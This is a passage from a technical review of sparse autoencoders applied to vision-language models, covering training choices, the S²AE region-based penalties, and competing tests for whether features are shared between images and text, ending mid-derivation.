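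An SAE can also be trained on the projector's output, before the language model processes it. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, compared an SAE trained there with one trained at layer 6 of LLaVA-1.5. In the images they inspected, both SAEs were active on the same core regions, and the layer 6 SAE was also active on additional patches. They describe these experiments as exploratory.

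### Training data

Zhang and colleagues formatted their images and text exactly as in fine-tuning, whereas earlier SAE studies used text in the pretraining format. The format probably matters, because an SAE may badly reconstruct kinds of input unlike its training data.

Rajaram and colleagues trained SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens from ShareGPT4V, a set of 1.2 million captioned images, then replaced LLaVA-NeXT's activations with the SAEs' reconstructions while it answered multiple-choice questions. Replacing activations only at the visual tokens lowered accuracy slightly. When they replaced activations at all tokens, accuracy fell to near chance and the model stopped giving coherent answers. They attribute this failure to the difference between captions and multiple-choice questions, which is plausible, since the reconstructions did fairly well on captions that the SAEs had not seen. Their SAEs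 also had only five active features per token on average, which may be too few for a complicated question.

Other studies use different training data. Lou and colleagues took 100,000 samples from Obelics, a collection of web documents with images between the paragraphs. MA-SAE uses 150,000 conversations about images. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, which introduces the S²AE method, takes images that Zhang and colleagues had collected and pairs each with a one-sentence caption generated by another model.

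### Dictionary size and sparsity

Zhang and colleagues wanted a large dictionary so that broad features would split into more specific ones, but doubling it to 262,144 features did not lower the loss. Lou and colleagues used dictionaries of 65,536 features for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 131,072 for Chameleon-7B, but only around 30,000 features in each were ever active during training. More than half of the smaller dictionary and about three quarters of the larger one were never used, so a dictionary's size is a poor guide to how many concepts an SAE has found.

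| Study | Model | Layer | Features | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 25 | 131,072 | 256 |
| Lou and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 16 | 65,536 | 192.5 on average |
| Lou and colleagues | Chameleon-7B | 8 | 131,072 | 50.1 on average |
| Rajaram and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 | about 32,000 | 5 on average |
| MA-SAE | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 16 | 20,480 | 64 |
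| S²AE | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 114,688 | at most 256 |

The number of active features ranges from 5 to 256, so "a feature" means rather different things in different rows. Zhang and colleagues chose 256 to be close to the number of active features in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. A TopK SAE normally uses its full number of features on every token, even one for a patch of empty sky. An SAE with an L1 penalty, like those of Lou and colleagues and Rajaram and colleagues, can use fewer features on simple tokens and more on complicated ones.

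### Weighting the two modalities

An image usually takes up many more tokens than the text about it. Suppose a picture has 576 visual tokens and its caption has 30 text tokens. *SalQ-VLM* (2025), a paper on compressing multimodal models by storing their weights less precisely, splits this kind of loss by modality:

L = Nᵥēᵥ + Nₜēₜ

Here Nᵥ and Nₜ are the numbers of visual and text tokens, and ēᵥ and ēₜ are their average errors. If the average errors are equal, the image contributes 576/606 of the loss, or 95%. The imbalance can be worse in LLaVA-NeXT, which cuts large images into tiles and encodes the tiles and a reduced copy of the whole image. Four tiles and the reduced copy would produce up to 2,880 visual tokens, raising the image's share to as much as 99%. Zhang and colleagues trained on these extra tokens too, but labelled features using only the 576 tokens of the reduced copy.

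The imbalance affects which features the SAE learns. A feature for a slight variation in background texture may lower the error on hundreds of tokens, while a feature for a particular word lowers it on one or two. With a limited dictionary and no weighting, the SAE is more likely to learn the texture feature.

MA-SAE averages the error within each modality first:

L = ½(MSEᵥ + MSEₜ)

MSEᵥ is the mean squared error over visual tokens, and MSEₜ is the mean squared error over text tokens. In the example, the loss now weights each text token's error by 1/60 and each visual token's by 1/1,152, so a text token has about 19 times the weight of a visual token. If the average errors are equal, each modality contributes half of the loss.

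This weighting corrects for the number of tokens but not for the size of the errors. If the mean squared error were four times as large for visual tokens as for text tokens, the image would still contribute 80% of the loss. Rajaram and colleagues instead balance the modalities by training on similar numbers of image and text tokens. On average this has the same effect as the weighted loss, but it leaves many visual tokens unused.

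There is little direct evidence on how much balancing helps. The MA-SAE experiments remove other parts of the method, including the loss that ties image and text features together, but do not test the balanced loss separately. In the S²AE study, between 18% and 27% of the ordinary SAEs' interpretable features had a meaning only in images, and between 5% and 7% only in text. This imbalance fits the expected pattern, but it may arise because pictures contain more to represent than one-sentence captions do.

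Equal weights aren't obviously right either, because most of the tokens that the model processes are visual, and someone studying its vision might want most of the dictionary to describe them. *SalQ-VLM* argues that many visual tokens are redundant, so a token's weight should depend on how much it matters to the model's output. Batra and colleagues trained on text tokens alone, giving visual tokens no weight.

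### SAEs trained with and without images

Lou and colleagues tested whether an SAE needs images in its training data. For each of three multimodal models, they trained one SAE on 100,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection, and another on the same number from Obelics. They called the SAEs trained on Obelics SAE-V, and later used them to rank training data for the multimodal models. One of the three models, Anole-7B, is a Chameleon variant that can also generate images.

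| Model | L0, trained on text | L0, trained on images and text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.5 | 192.5 |
| Chameleon-7B | 24,757.6 | 50.1 |
| Anole-7B | 62.1 | 50.1 |

On Chameleon, the text SAE activated about 19% of its dictionary for an average token, so its output was not usefully sparse. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the visual tokens, which the SAE was not trained on. That can't be the full explanation, because the text SAE for Anole was not trained on visual tokens either, and its L0 was normal.

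The text SAE for Anole still failed. On both Chameleon and Anole, using the text SAE's reconstruction gave a worse result than setting the activations to zero. This can happen when a reconstruction points in the wrong direction. If the true activation is (3, 4), replacing it with zeros gives a squared error of 25, while a reconstruction of (6, −1) gives 34. Anole's result also shows that an SAE can have a normal L0 and still fail on images. This kind of failure would be even easier to miss with a TopK SAE, because its L0 can never exceed k.

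SAE-V reconstructed activations better than the text SAE on all three models. Across the multimodal models, its reconstruction loss was 38.3% of the text SAE's. Lou and colleagues define this loss as squared error, but they also report a nonzero loss for the original activations, which would have a squared error of zero. So the figures probably measure how badly the model predicts tokens when the SAE's reconstructions replace the original activations.

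SAE-V clearly did better on Chameleon and Anole, where it was more accurate with fewer features. On LLaVA-NeXT, it used twice as many features per token, which makes good reconstruction easier and may explain some of its advantage. Lou and colleagues attribute the extra features to the visual tokens. Training both SAEs to the same L0 would have shown how much the images contributed.

#### Transfer to the original language model

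Lou and colleagues also applied the SAEs to Mistral-7B, the text-only model that LLaVA-NeXT-7B was built on. SAE-V again had the lowest loss, even on text. Across the text-only models, its loss was 50.6% of the text SAE's. Training on images as well as text therefore does not seem to make an SAE worse at text, although the difference in L0 could again explain part of the gain.

Two SAEs trained on text from the Pile, one using activations from Mistral and the other from LLaVA-NeXT, had nearly the same loss in every test. This suggests that LLaVA-NeXT's training left the representation of text largely intact, and that the SAE's training data matter more than whether the activations come from the model before or after multimodal training. SAE-V transferred well but did not reconstruct activations perfectly. In the worst case, the loss with SAE-V was 67% above that of the original model.

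#### Why the fusion architecture matters

The text SAE failed on Chameleon but not on LLaVA-NeXT, which may seem odd because one might expect an early-fusion model like Chameleon to represent images and text similarly.

The likely reason is that LLaVA-NeXT's text features existed before it received any images, and its training then optimized the projector to produce visual tokens the language model could use. Some of those tokens may therefore fit features that an SAE has learned from text. Chameleon could develop separate directions for image tokens while it was still learning language, since a model can process both modalities with the same weights without using the same directions for both.

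Depth could also explain part of the difference. Lou and colleagues placed their SAEs at layer 16 in LLaVA-NeXT but at layer 8 in Chameleon and Anole. Kravets and colleagues found that text SAEs fit visual tokens poorly in the early layers of ordinary Gemma models and better in the late ones. Comparing the models at the same depth would separate the two explanations. People working with an early-fusion model can't assume that a text SAE will carry over, even roughly.

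### Why patches are harder than words

The recipe so far treats a patch like a word, but a word has meaning, while patches are cut on a grid that ignores what is in the picture. One patch may contain the edge of a hat and some of the wall behind it, and one dog may cover fifty patches. The SAE reconstructs each patch's activation separately, and its loss has no term for whether neighbouring patches belong to the same object.

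The S²AE study shows some of the resulting errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The ordinary SAE's best feature for a hat is also active on the wearer's black suit, probably because the colours are similar. Another feature is active on one glass on a table but not on a second glass further away.

The study also uses the image-text encoder SigLIP 2 to measure how similar the examples that activate each feature are to one another. At layer 15, among features with a meaning in both modalities, the average similarity was 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text. This fits the view that visual features are less coherent, but part of the gap may come from SigLIP 2 itself, which may give any two short captions more similar vectors than any two pictures.

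### S²AE: training with regions instead of single patches

S²AE tries to supply the missing structure by grouping image patches into regions and penalising features whose activations do not match those regions. It derives the regions from the model's attention rather than from objects marked by people, assuming that patches of the same object attend to one another.

1. For every pair of patches, S²AE averages the attention between them over all layers and adds the two directions together. Strong attention counts as a short distance dᴬ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
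2. It computes the distance dˢ between the two patches in the grid, as the number of rows plus the number of columns between them, and scales this in the same way.
3. It combines the two as d = dᴬ × (dˢ)^α, with α = 0.02.
4. It starts with every patch as its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups until 20 regions remain.

α is so small that moving a patch from a tenth of the maximum distance to the full distance increases d by less than 5%. Even so, this small correction for position made the groups more compact, because attention alone left stray patches far from the rest of their region.

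S²AE then measures how strongly each feature j is active in each region g:

s(g, j) = √( Σₚ z(p, j)² )

where z(p, j) is the activation of feature j on patch p and the sum runs over the patches in the region. Two penalties use these values. Exclusive sparsity discourages a feature from being active in several regions of the same image:

L_ES = (1/N) Σⱼ ( Σ_g s(g, j) )²

For each of the N features, it adds up the strengths over all regions and squares the total. Group sparsity encourages the patches in a region to use the same few features:

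L_GS = (1/G) Σ_g Σⱼ s(g, j)

For each of the G regions, S²AE adds up the strengths of all features. The full loss is the ordinary TopK loss plus 0.1 × L_ES and 0.01 × L_GS. Both penalties depend on whether a feature is active, not how strongly, so they do not shrink the activations as an L1 penalty does.

Suppose, for example, that a feature is active on four patches of a bench and nowhere else. Its strength there is √4 = 2, and its exclusive penalty, leaving out constant factors, is 2² = 4. If it is instead active on two patches of the bench and two of the grass, its strength is √2 in each region, and the penalty doubles to (√2 + √2)² = 8 even though the number of active patches is the same.

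Now suppose four patches of the bench each activate a different feature. The exclusive penalty is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, the same as when all four share one feature. The group penalty is 4 with separate features and 2 with a shared one, so only the group penalty encourages sharing.

#### Results

At layer 15 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average overlap between a feature's active patches and its best-matching region was 0.594 with S²AE, compared with 0.516 with an ordinary TopK SAE. Both SAEs explained more than 99% of the variance. S²AE used between 180 and 215 active features per token, depending on the layer, compared with 256 for the ordinary SAE.

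The improvement in overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study treats automatically grouped regions as the correct answer, and the penalties use the same kind of regions in training. A higher score therefore shows that the penalties worked as intended, but not necessarily that the features match objects better. Testing that would require regions marked by people.

Testing each penalty separately also gave mixed results. The study measured overlap with regions and the extent to which patches within a region activate the same features.

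| Penalties | Overlap with regions | Agreement within regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive only | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group only | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive sparsity penalty accounts for the whole gain in overlap, but it also makes patches in the same region agree much less. The group sparsity penalty restores some of that agreement, though it is still lower with both penalties than with neither. This may be because the easiest way to keep a feature out of other regions is to make it active on fewer patches overall.

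The SigLIP 2 similarity scores are a more independent check, and they are also mixed. At layer 15, the image score for features with a meaning in both modalities rose from 0.492 to 0.518, and their text score rose from 0.869 to 0.881 even though the penalties apply only to images. For features with a meaning only in images, the image score fell from 0.479 to 0.441, and these features grew from 27% to 58% of the total. The average image score across the two groups, weighted by their size, fell slightly, from about 0.49 to 0.47. At layer 5, the image score rose for both groups.

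S²AE also changed how many features the two modalities shared. At layer 15, the study's automatic labelling gave 68% of the ordinary SAE's features a meaning in both images and text, but only 40% of S²AE's. The two meanings matched in 32.2% of these features for the ordinary SAE and 34.8% for S²AE. Multiplying these shares shows that the proportion of all labelled features with matching meanings in both modalities fell from about 22% to 14% with S²AE. At layer 5, the same calculation shows a rise from about 23% to 24%.

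## How can one tell whether a feature is shared by images and text?

The number of cross-modal features found in an SAE depends heavily on the test. Most tests check whether a feature is active in both modalities, but few check whether it represents the same thing in both. For example, a good test should reject a feature that responds to dogs in pictures and to numbers in text. The table gives such a feature's activations on four captioned pictures, treating each picture and each caption as a single token.

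| Caption | Activation on the picture | Activation on the caption |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog on a beach" | 7 | 0 |
| "A dog with two bowls" | 1 | 1 |
| "Three buses" | 0 | 3 |
| "Four cups" | 0 | 4 |

### The tests, applied to one feature

The simplest test is co-occurrence. Lou and colleagues count a feature as co-occurring if it is active on at least one text token and at least one visual token. The invented feature passes because of the second picture and its caption. One weak activation in each modality is enough, so many noisy features will pass too.

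Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, compare average activations instead:

modality score = m_img / (m_img + m_txt)

Here m_img is the feature's mean activation over images and m_txt is its mean activation over texts. A score near 1 means the feature is active almost only on images, and a score near 0 means it is active almost only on text. In the example, both means are 2, so the score is 0.5, which means the feature is equally active on images and text on average.

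The Modality Dominance Score (MDS), from Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, takes a ratio for each of M image-caption pairs and then averages the ratios:

MDS = (1/M) Σᵢ |z_img,i| / (|z_img,i| + |z_txt,i|)

The four ratios are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the feature's score is their average, 0.375. Yan and colleagues call a feature image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the average for all features, text-dominant if it is more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise. A feature's label therefore depends on the other features' scores. If the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the invented feature is cross-modal, but if they are 0.6 and 0.1, it is text-dominant. The ratio is also undefined when both activations are zero, as they are for most pairs if the feature is sparse. Yan and colleagues introduced the score for the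 dimensions of CLIP's own output vectors, where both activations are rarely zero.

The equal-energy criterion comes from Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*. They define energy as the mean squared activation and assume that a shared feature has the same energy in both modalities. The invented feature fails because its energy is 12.5 on images and 6.5 on text. No real feature would match exactly, so in practice they divide a feature's image energy by the sum of its image and text energies, and count the feature as shared if the result is between 0.05 and 0.95. The invented feature passes this looser test with a score of 0.66. The range is wide, since a feature at 0.95 has 19 times as much energy on images as on text. They report that the exact cut-off matters little because most features score close to 0, 0.5 or 1.

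The modality score and the equal-energy criterion do not use the pairing of captions with pictures, so shuffling the captions would change neither result. They can show that a feature is confined to one modality, but not that a feature represents the same concept in both.

Papadimitriou and colleagues' Bridge score does use the pairing. For features i and j with decoder directions dᵢ and dⱼ, it is

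Bᵢⱼ = mean(activation of i on an image × activation of j on its caption) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

This measure is meant for pairs of features, but it can also compare a feature with itself, in which case the cosine is 1. The invented feature then scores (0 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.25. If the captions that activated it most strongly had belonged to the pictures that activated it most strongly, the same activation values would have given a score of 7.75.

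Suppose a second feature responds to the word "dog", with activations of 5 and 4 on the first two captions, and its direction has a cosine of 0.8 with that of the first feature. Their Bridge score is 9.75 × 0.8 = 7.8, which correctly identifies the second feature as the textual counterpart of the dog pictures. But the score has no natural scale. Doubling all activations quadruples it, and two features that are active on nearly everything will have a high score.

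Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, test the content more directly. Their multimodal monosemanticity score uses a separate image-text encoder to measure the similarity between every image and every text that activate a feature. It then averages these similarities, weighted by the product of the two activations. If related pictures and captions have a similarity of 0.8 and unrelated ones 0.1, the invented feature scores 0.19, because the only caption activating it that is related to the dog pictures, "A dog with two bowls", carries just 8 of the total weight of 64. A feature that responds to dogs in both modalities would score about 0.8. The score is only as reliable as the separate encoder, which for images was another version of CLIP.

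The last test is SAE-V's cross-modal weight. Lou and colleagues take the K text tokens and K visual tokens on which a feature is most active, and rank each list by activation. They then average the cosine similarity between the model's hidden states for tokens of the same rank:

ω = (1/K) Σᵣ cos(tᵣ, vᵣ)

With K = 2, the visual tokens come from the first and second pictures, and the text tokens are "Four cups" and "Three buses", in that order. Suppose the visual tokens' hidden states point along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the text tokens' along (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The cosine is 0.6 for both the first visual and text tokens and the second, so the weight is 0.6.

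| Test | Result | Is the feature shared? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Active on both | Yes |
| Modality score | 0.5 | Yes |
| Modality Dominance Score | 0.375 | Depends on the other features |
| Equal energy, exact | 12.5 and 6.5 | No |
| Equal energy, share of 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.66 | Yes |
| Bridge score with itself | 0.25 out of a possible 7.75 | Probably not |
| Multimodal monosemanticity | 0.19 | No |
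| SAE-V's cross-modal weight | 0.6 | No fixed cut-off |

### Why SAE-V's weight is hard to interpret

Pairing tokens by rank is arbitrary, because tokens of equal rank will often come from unrelated samples. There is no particular reason to compare the top text token with the top visual token rather than with the second. If the activation on "Three buses" were 5 instead of 3, the two text tokens would swap places and the weight would rise from 0.6 to 1, although the feature would still respond to dogs in pictures and numbers in text. Averaging over all K² pairs would avoid this, and gives 0.8 in either order.

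Hidden states can also be similar for reasons unrelated to the feature, such as a component common to all tokens in a layer. If all four vectors in the example had a third coordinate of 2, the weight would rise from 0.6 to 0.92. To account for this, researchers could subtract the average hidden state first, or compare the weight with the weight computed for randomly chosen text and visual tokens.

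Lou and colleagues' test on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, does not settle whether the weight measures sharing. They scored each image patch by the sum of the weights of its active features, kept the highest-scoring quarter of the patches, and had the model classify the image. Accuracy stayed near 70%, but it also did when they ranked patches by the number of active features or by total activation, neither of which involves text. The sum of the weights also tends to rise with the number of active features.

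### What the tests find in joint embedding models

Papadimitriou and colleagues applied the modality score to SAEs trained on the image and text vectors of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. In all four, the scores clustered near 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. They describe almost all the features as single-modality, but show the distributions only as histograms, without percentages. The pattern was stronger when they weighted features by average activation, with nearly all the activation belonging to features used for only one modality.

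This weighting matters because most features are hardly used. In SigLIP2, 512 of the 4,096 features accounted for about 99% of total activation. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained the SAE with five different random seeds, the average similarity between matched features was 0.16 for the full dictionaries and 0.92 for the 512 most active features. Varying the training mixture from five images per text to five texts per image changed how many features belonged to each modality, but the most active features stayed much the same. An unweighted count of shared features therefore depends partly on the SAE's training data and random seed.

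#### Activity and direction can disagree

A feature that is active only on images does not necessarily point in the direction that separates images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by projecting image and text vectors onto each feature's direction and measuring how accurately the result identified the modality. An accuracy of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. Many features scored close to 0.5, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, so their directions are nearly orthogonal to the one that separates the modalities. But many of the most active features scored close to 1.

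Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the SAE's sparsity step. For example, if projections onto a feature's direction reach 1.0 for images and 1.2 for captions, and a feature needs about 1.1 to be among the top k, it will be active only on captions, even if the two distributions overlap almost completely. They conclude that many features that are active in only one modality carry meaning common to both.

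Some features may well be shared by images and text, but an accuracy near 0.5 is weak evidence for it. A direction that singles out 1% of images and doesn't separate the rest from text would also score barely above chance, even if it represented something found only in images. Rarely used features were especially common among those near chance, so the test may partly be measuring rarity.

The Bridge score gives better evidence of common meaning, because it requires two features to be active on matching images and captions. For example, it connected an image feature for surfboards with a cluster of text features for related descriptions. But it also multiplies co-activation by the similarity of the features' directions, so it can underrate genuine pairs. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) picked out an image feature and a text feature for each of 65 object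 categories. The average cosine distance between the two directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. A pair at that angle gets about half the score it would get from co-activation alone.

#### How many features are shared?

Yan and colleagues' counts are hard to reconcile with their own definition. For a CLIP model with 1,024 output dimensions, their table lists 426 as image-dominant (42%), 554 as text-dominant (54%) and 44 as cross-modal (4%), yet they write that cross-modal features are the majority. Under their stated rule, the 96% outside the cross-modal group would all be more than one standard deviation from the average. That is possible only if nearly all of them are almost exactly one standard deviation away, so the counts probably come from a different rule.

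Their check on the categories also found small effects. Removing the image-dominant dimensions lowered image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, while removing equally many random dimensions lowered it to 75.7%. For text, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 68.3% without the text-dominant dimensions and to 69.3% without random ones.

Kaushik and colleagues tested for shared features by classifying images. They compared each image's features with those of each class name, which works only if images and text activate some of the same features. With a standard TopK SAE on CLIP, this method reached 30.3% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 68.6% for CLIP's original vectors. Some of the drop may come from information the SAE lost rather than from a lack of shared features.

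Dhimoïla and colleagues dispute the view that single-modality features account for the connection between images and text. They divided the total Bridge score of pairs with at least one shared feature by the total for pairs with none. On the same CLIP model, the ratio was 1.98 with a TopK SAE but 0.33 with one based on matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time to explain the remaining error. The SAE's design therefore determined which group of pairs appeared to contribute more to the connection.

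They also removed all single-modality features from the matching-pursuit SAEs' reconstructions and tested whether images could still be matched to their captions. The share of correct matches fell by 22 percentage points for the smaller CLIP model, but by less than 4 points for each of the other five models. So in those five, the shared features were nearly sufficient for matching, even though the SAEs weren't specially trained to make features shared.

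When Dhimoïla and colleagues added a training penalty that favours shared features, most features became shared. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) made sparsity part of CLIP's own training and also found mostly shared features, using Papadimitriou and colleagues' test. The finding that most features belong to one modality is therefore partly a result of how standard SAEs are trained.

### What the tests find in multimodal language models

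In *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) compared features' labels instead of their activations. They examined the first 5,000 features of an SAE on LLaVA-NeXT-8B. A larger model, LLaVA-72B, labelled each feature once from its top images and once from its top texts. They counted a feature as multimodal if two text encoders both gave its labels a cosine similarity above 0.8. Of the features that received a label, 2,291 were textual (79%), 470 visual (16%) and 132 multimodal (5%).

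This test would probably reject the invented feature, since "dogs" and "numbers" are different labels. But it would give the feature whichever label fitted its examples better, which hides that the feature responds to two unrelated things. The result also depends strongly on the cut-off. Of the 249 features with both labels, 223 counted as multimodal at a cut-off of 0.7, 132 at 0.8 and only 23 at 0.9.

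The two labels were also not independent, because LLaVA-72B received the accompanying question and answer when it labelled images, and the accompanying image when it labelled text. If the top texts for a feature all came with pictures of dogs, the text label might mention dogs even when the texts did not. This could inflate the number of matches. The higher share of about 22% in the S²AE study comes from a different model, layer and labelling procedure, so the gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

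Olson and colleagues compared the 1% of features in LLaVA-1.5 that were most active for images of an ImageNet class with the 1% most active for the same class in text. The two sets overlapped for most of the classes they examined. Some overlap is likely for any two inputs, because some features are active on almost everything. Comparing this overlap with the overlap for mismatched classes, such as pictures of dogs and the word "truck", would help show whether it is specific to the class.

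### Text tokens that have already seen the image

In multimodal language models such as LLaVA, text tokens can absorb information from an earlier image, so a feature that is active on a caption token may reflect the image rather than the caption. Tests on CLIP avoid this problem because CLIP encodes captions and images separately.

All the tests above depend on which activations count as "text". Researchers usually decide this by token type. For example, *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* assigns each token to vision or text. But text tokens can absorb visual information, so a feature that responds only to visual information could be active on both types of token and be mistaken for a cross-modal feature.

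One can separate the two by keeping the text fixed and removing or replacing the image. The table shows two invented features at the word "dog" in a caption.

| Input | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Caption after its own picture of a dog | 5 | 5 |
| Caption without a picture | 5 | 0 |
| Caption after a picture of a bus | 5 | 0 |

Features A and B look identical on ordinary captioned pictures, but the other two rows show that A responds to the word and B to the picture. It is best to use both controls, because each has a drawback. Removing the picture changes the position of every text token and makes the input unlike most multimodal training data, while a mismatched picture contradicts the caption, which may itself affect the model. Putting the text before the image also works, because tokens in these models can't attend to later ones.

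Batra and colleagues have come closest to running this control by swapping images, which lowered the mean activation of their selected features. When they instead replaced the spatial questions with neutral requests, about 60% of the candidate spatial features stayed active. Many features at text tokens thus depend on the image. But they were looking for features changed by multimodal training, and the fall in mean activation doesn't show how many features would stay active on text alone. Nobody appears to have used the control to count the cross-modal features in a whole dictionary.

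Venhoff and colleagues avoided the problem in their label check by leaving out text tokens that follow an image, because these contain features from the question anyway. Lanza and colleagues used text samples that came with images, so some of their 132 multimodal features may resemble feature B.

The same problem affects Rajaram and colleagues' finding that image and text representations in LLaVA-NeXT-7B are largely separate but increasingly shared in deeper layers. Much of the image information has reached the text tokens by the middle layers, so some of the apparent sharing in deeper layers may be visual information stored at text positions.

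Another of their experiments is less affected by this problem. They derived directions for ImageNet classes from text alone, using either the model's output matrix or its hidden states for the class names, and added them to the visual tokens to try to change what the model described. These directions worked no better than random ones, whereas directions derived from images did change the descriptions. This suggests that the model uses different directions for a class in text and in images. However, the experiment tested whole classes rather than individual SAE features, and a class name on its own may be a poor source for the direction the model uses in longer text.

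## Why does one concept often become two features?

A picture of a jet and the word "jet" often activate different features of the same SAE. Researchers explain this modality split in two ways. Kaushik and colleagues attribute it to the SAE's training objective, which does not reward using one feature for both. Lee and colleagues argue that the embedding model represents the picture and the word along different directions, so an accurate SAE needs two features. Both groups studied joint embedding models such as CLIP.

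Lee and colleagues measured the split with the object labels in COCO. They trained one SAE on image and text vectors together. For each of 65 object categories, they found the feature that best separated images containing the object from images without it, and the feature that best separated captions mentioning the object from other captions. The same feature was best in both modalities for only 16 of the 65 categories.

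The split is rarely complete, however. Kaushik and colleagues define a modality-split dictionary as one in which an image and a text never share an active feature, and their own SAEs are far from that. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP's vectors for COCO and ran it on 10,000 unseen pairs. 2,118 features were active only on images, 652 only on text and 5,364 on both. This is a lenient count of shared features, since one activation in each modality is enough. The proportion also varies between models: among features that activated at all, 46% were active on both modalities in SigLIP2 and 82% in AIMv2.

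### The training objective

Kaushik and colleagues prove that a better-aligned dictionary exists whenever a fully split one does. They consider n image-caption pairs, each vector having length one, and make two assumptions:

- The two vectors of every pair point in broadly the same direction. Their dot product x·y is above some positive number c.
- A fully split dictionary of p features reconstructs all 2n vectors exactly, with at most K active features per vector and no negative activations.

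There is then a dictionary of p + n features that also reconstructs every vector exactly. It uses at most K + 1 active features per vector, and each image shares at least one active feature with its caption.

The proof starts by writing the dot product of an image and its caption in terms of their features:

x·y = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(wᵢ·vⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of the image's and the caption's features, and wᵢ and vⱼ are their decoder directions. The left side is positive and no activation is negative, so at least one wᵢ·vⱼ must be positive. The proof takes such a pair, splits vⱼ into a part along wᵢ and a remainder perpendicular to it, and adds the remainder to the dictionary as a new feature. The caption can now use wᵢ and the remainder instead of vⱼ, so it shares wᵢ with the image. Repeating this for every pair adds at most n features.

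If the seen jet has the direction (1, 0) and the written jet has the direction (0.5, 0.87), the remainder has the direction (0, 1). The written jet is then 0.5 times the seen-jet feature plus 0.87 times the remainder feature.

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that poor alignment comes partly from training SAEs on reconstruction alone, not just from models failing to represent concepts as directions. The theorem supports this only weakly. Its proof requires the two directions to have a positive dot product but not to represent the same concept, so a caption about a jet might share a "sky" feature with its picture. A feature active on every image and caption would also satisfy the theorem, even though it couldn't distinguish jets from anything else.

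The new dictionary can also be very large. The CC3M dataset, which both groups used, has about 2.8 million usable pairs, so the guarantee allows for 2.8 million extra features on top of a few thousand. That is the worst case, because pairs that involve the same two directions can share a remainder.

### Different directions in the model

Lee and colleagues start from a different picture of the data. They assume that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths zᵢ, but that each concept may have one direction φᵢ in images and another, ψᵢ, in text:

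x = Σᵢ zᵢφᵢ  and  y = Σᵢ zᵢψᵢ

One SAE was trained on image vectors and a separate one on text vectors to test whether a concept has different directions in the two modalities. Training a single SAE on both would already have determined whether the two directions were merged. Separate SAEs also have separate biases, which can absorb a constant offset between the modalities, so the modality gap need not show up in every decoder direction.

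Features of separate SAEs have no common numbering, so Lee and colleagues matched them by co-activation. For every pair of an image feature and a text feature, they computed the correlation between the image feature's activation on an image and the text feature's activation on its caption. They then measured the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the two features' decoder directions.

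Pairs with a higher correlation tended to be closer together, but even those with a correlation of 0.8 or more did not cluster near a distance of zero. This held for CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, and for larger versions of all four. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42.

The average distance of 0.511 for the 65 COCO categories comes from a separate check that does not use co-activation. For each category, Lee and colleagues again chose the image SAE feature and the text SAE feature that best separated examples with the object from examples without it. They scored each feature by the probability that it was more active on a random example with the object than on a random example without it, counting ties as half.

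They suggest that the mismatch may come from contrastive training, which raises the dot product of matching images and captions. When concepts are rare, the average dot product is roughly proportional to

Σᵢ (φᵢ·ψᵢ) × (mean squared activation of concept i)

Aligning the two directions of a common or strong concept therefore raises the total more than aligning those of a rare or weak one. With limited data or a limited model, the directions of rare concepts may stay misaligned. Lee and colleagues did not test this directly.

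They also prove that if matching vectors have an average cosine below one, at least one concept must have two different directions. But they assume that both vectors contain exactly the same concepts. A real caption leaves out much of what is in the picture, which would lower the cosine even if every shared concept had a single direction.

### Why reconstruction favours two features

Suppose that concepts are so rare that an input almost never contains two of them. The reconstruction loss is then approximately proportional to a sum with one term for each direction:

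Σ m(θ) ‖θ − θ̂‖²

The sum runs over the 2n directions of n concepts. θ̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of direction θ, and m(θ) is the mean squared activation of the concept when it is present. Lee and colleagues analyze a simplified SAE with no biases, the same weights for encoding and decoding, and only one active feature per input. This SAE can reconstruct θ perfectly only if θ is one of its decoder directions. With at least 2n features, the loss is therefore lowest when every direction has its own feature. A concept whose two directions differ at all gets two features, because the loss has no term that rewards sharing.

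The cost of sharing is easy to work out for a single concept. Let its image direction be φ = (1, 0) and its text direction ψ = (0.5, 0.87), so that their cosine is 0.5. Two features reconstruct both without error. With one shared direction w of length one, the best reconstruction of an image vector zφ is its projection onto w, which leaves a squared error of

z²(1 − (w·φ)²)

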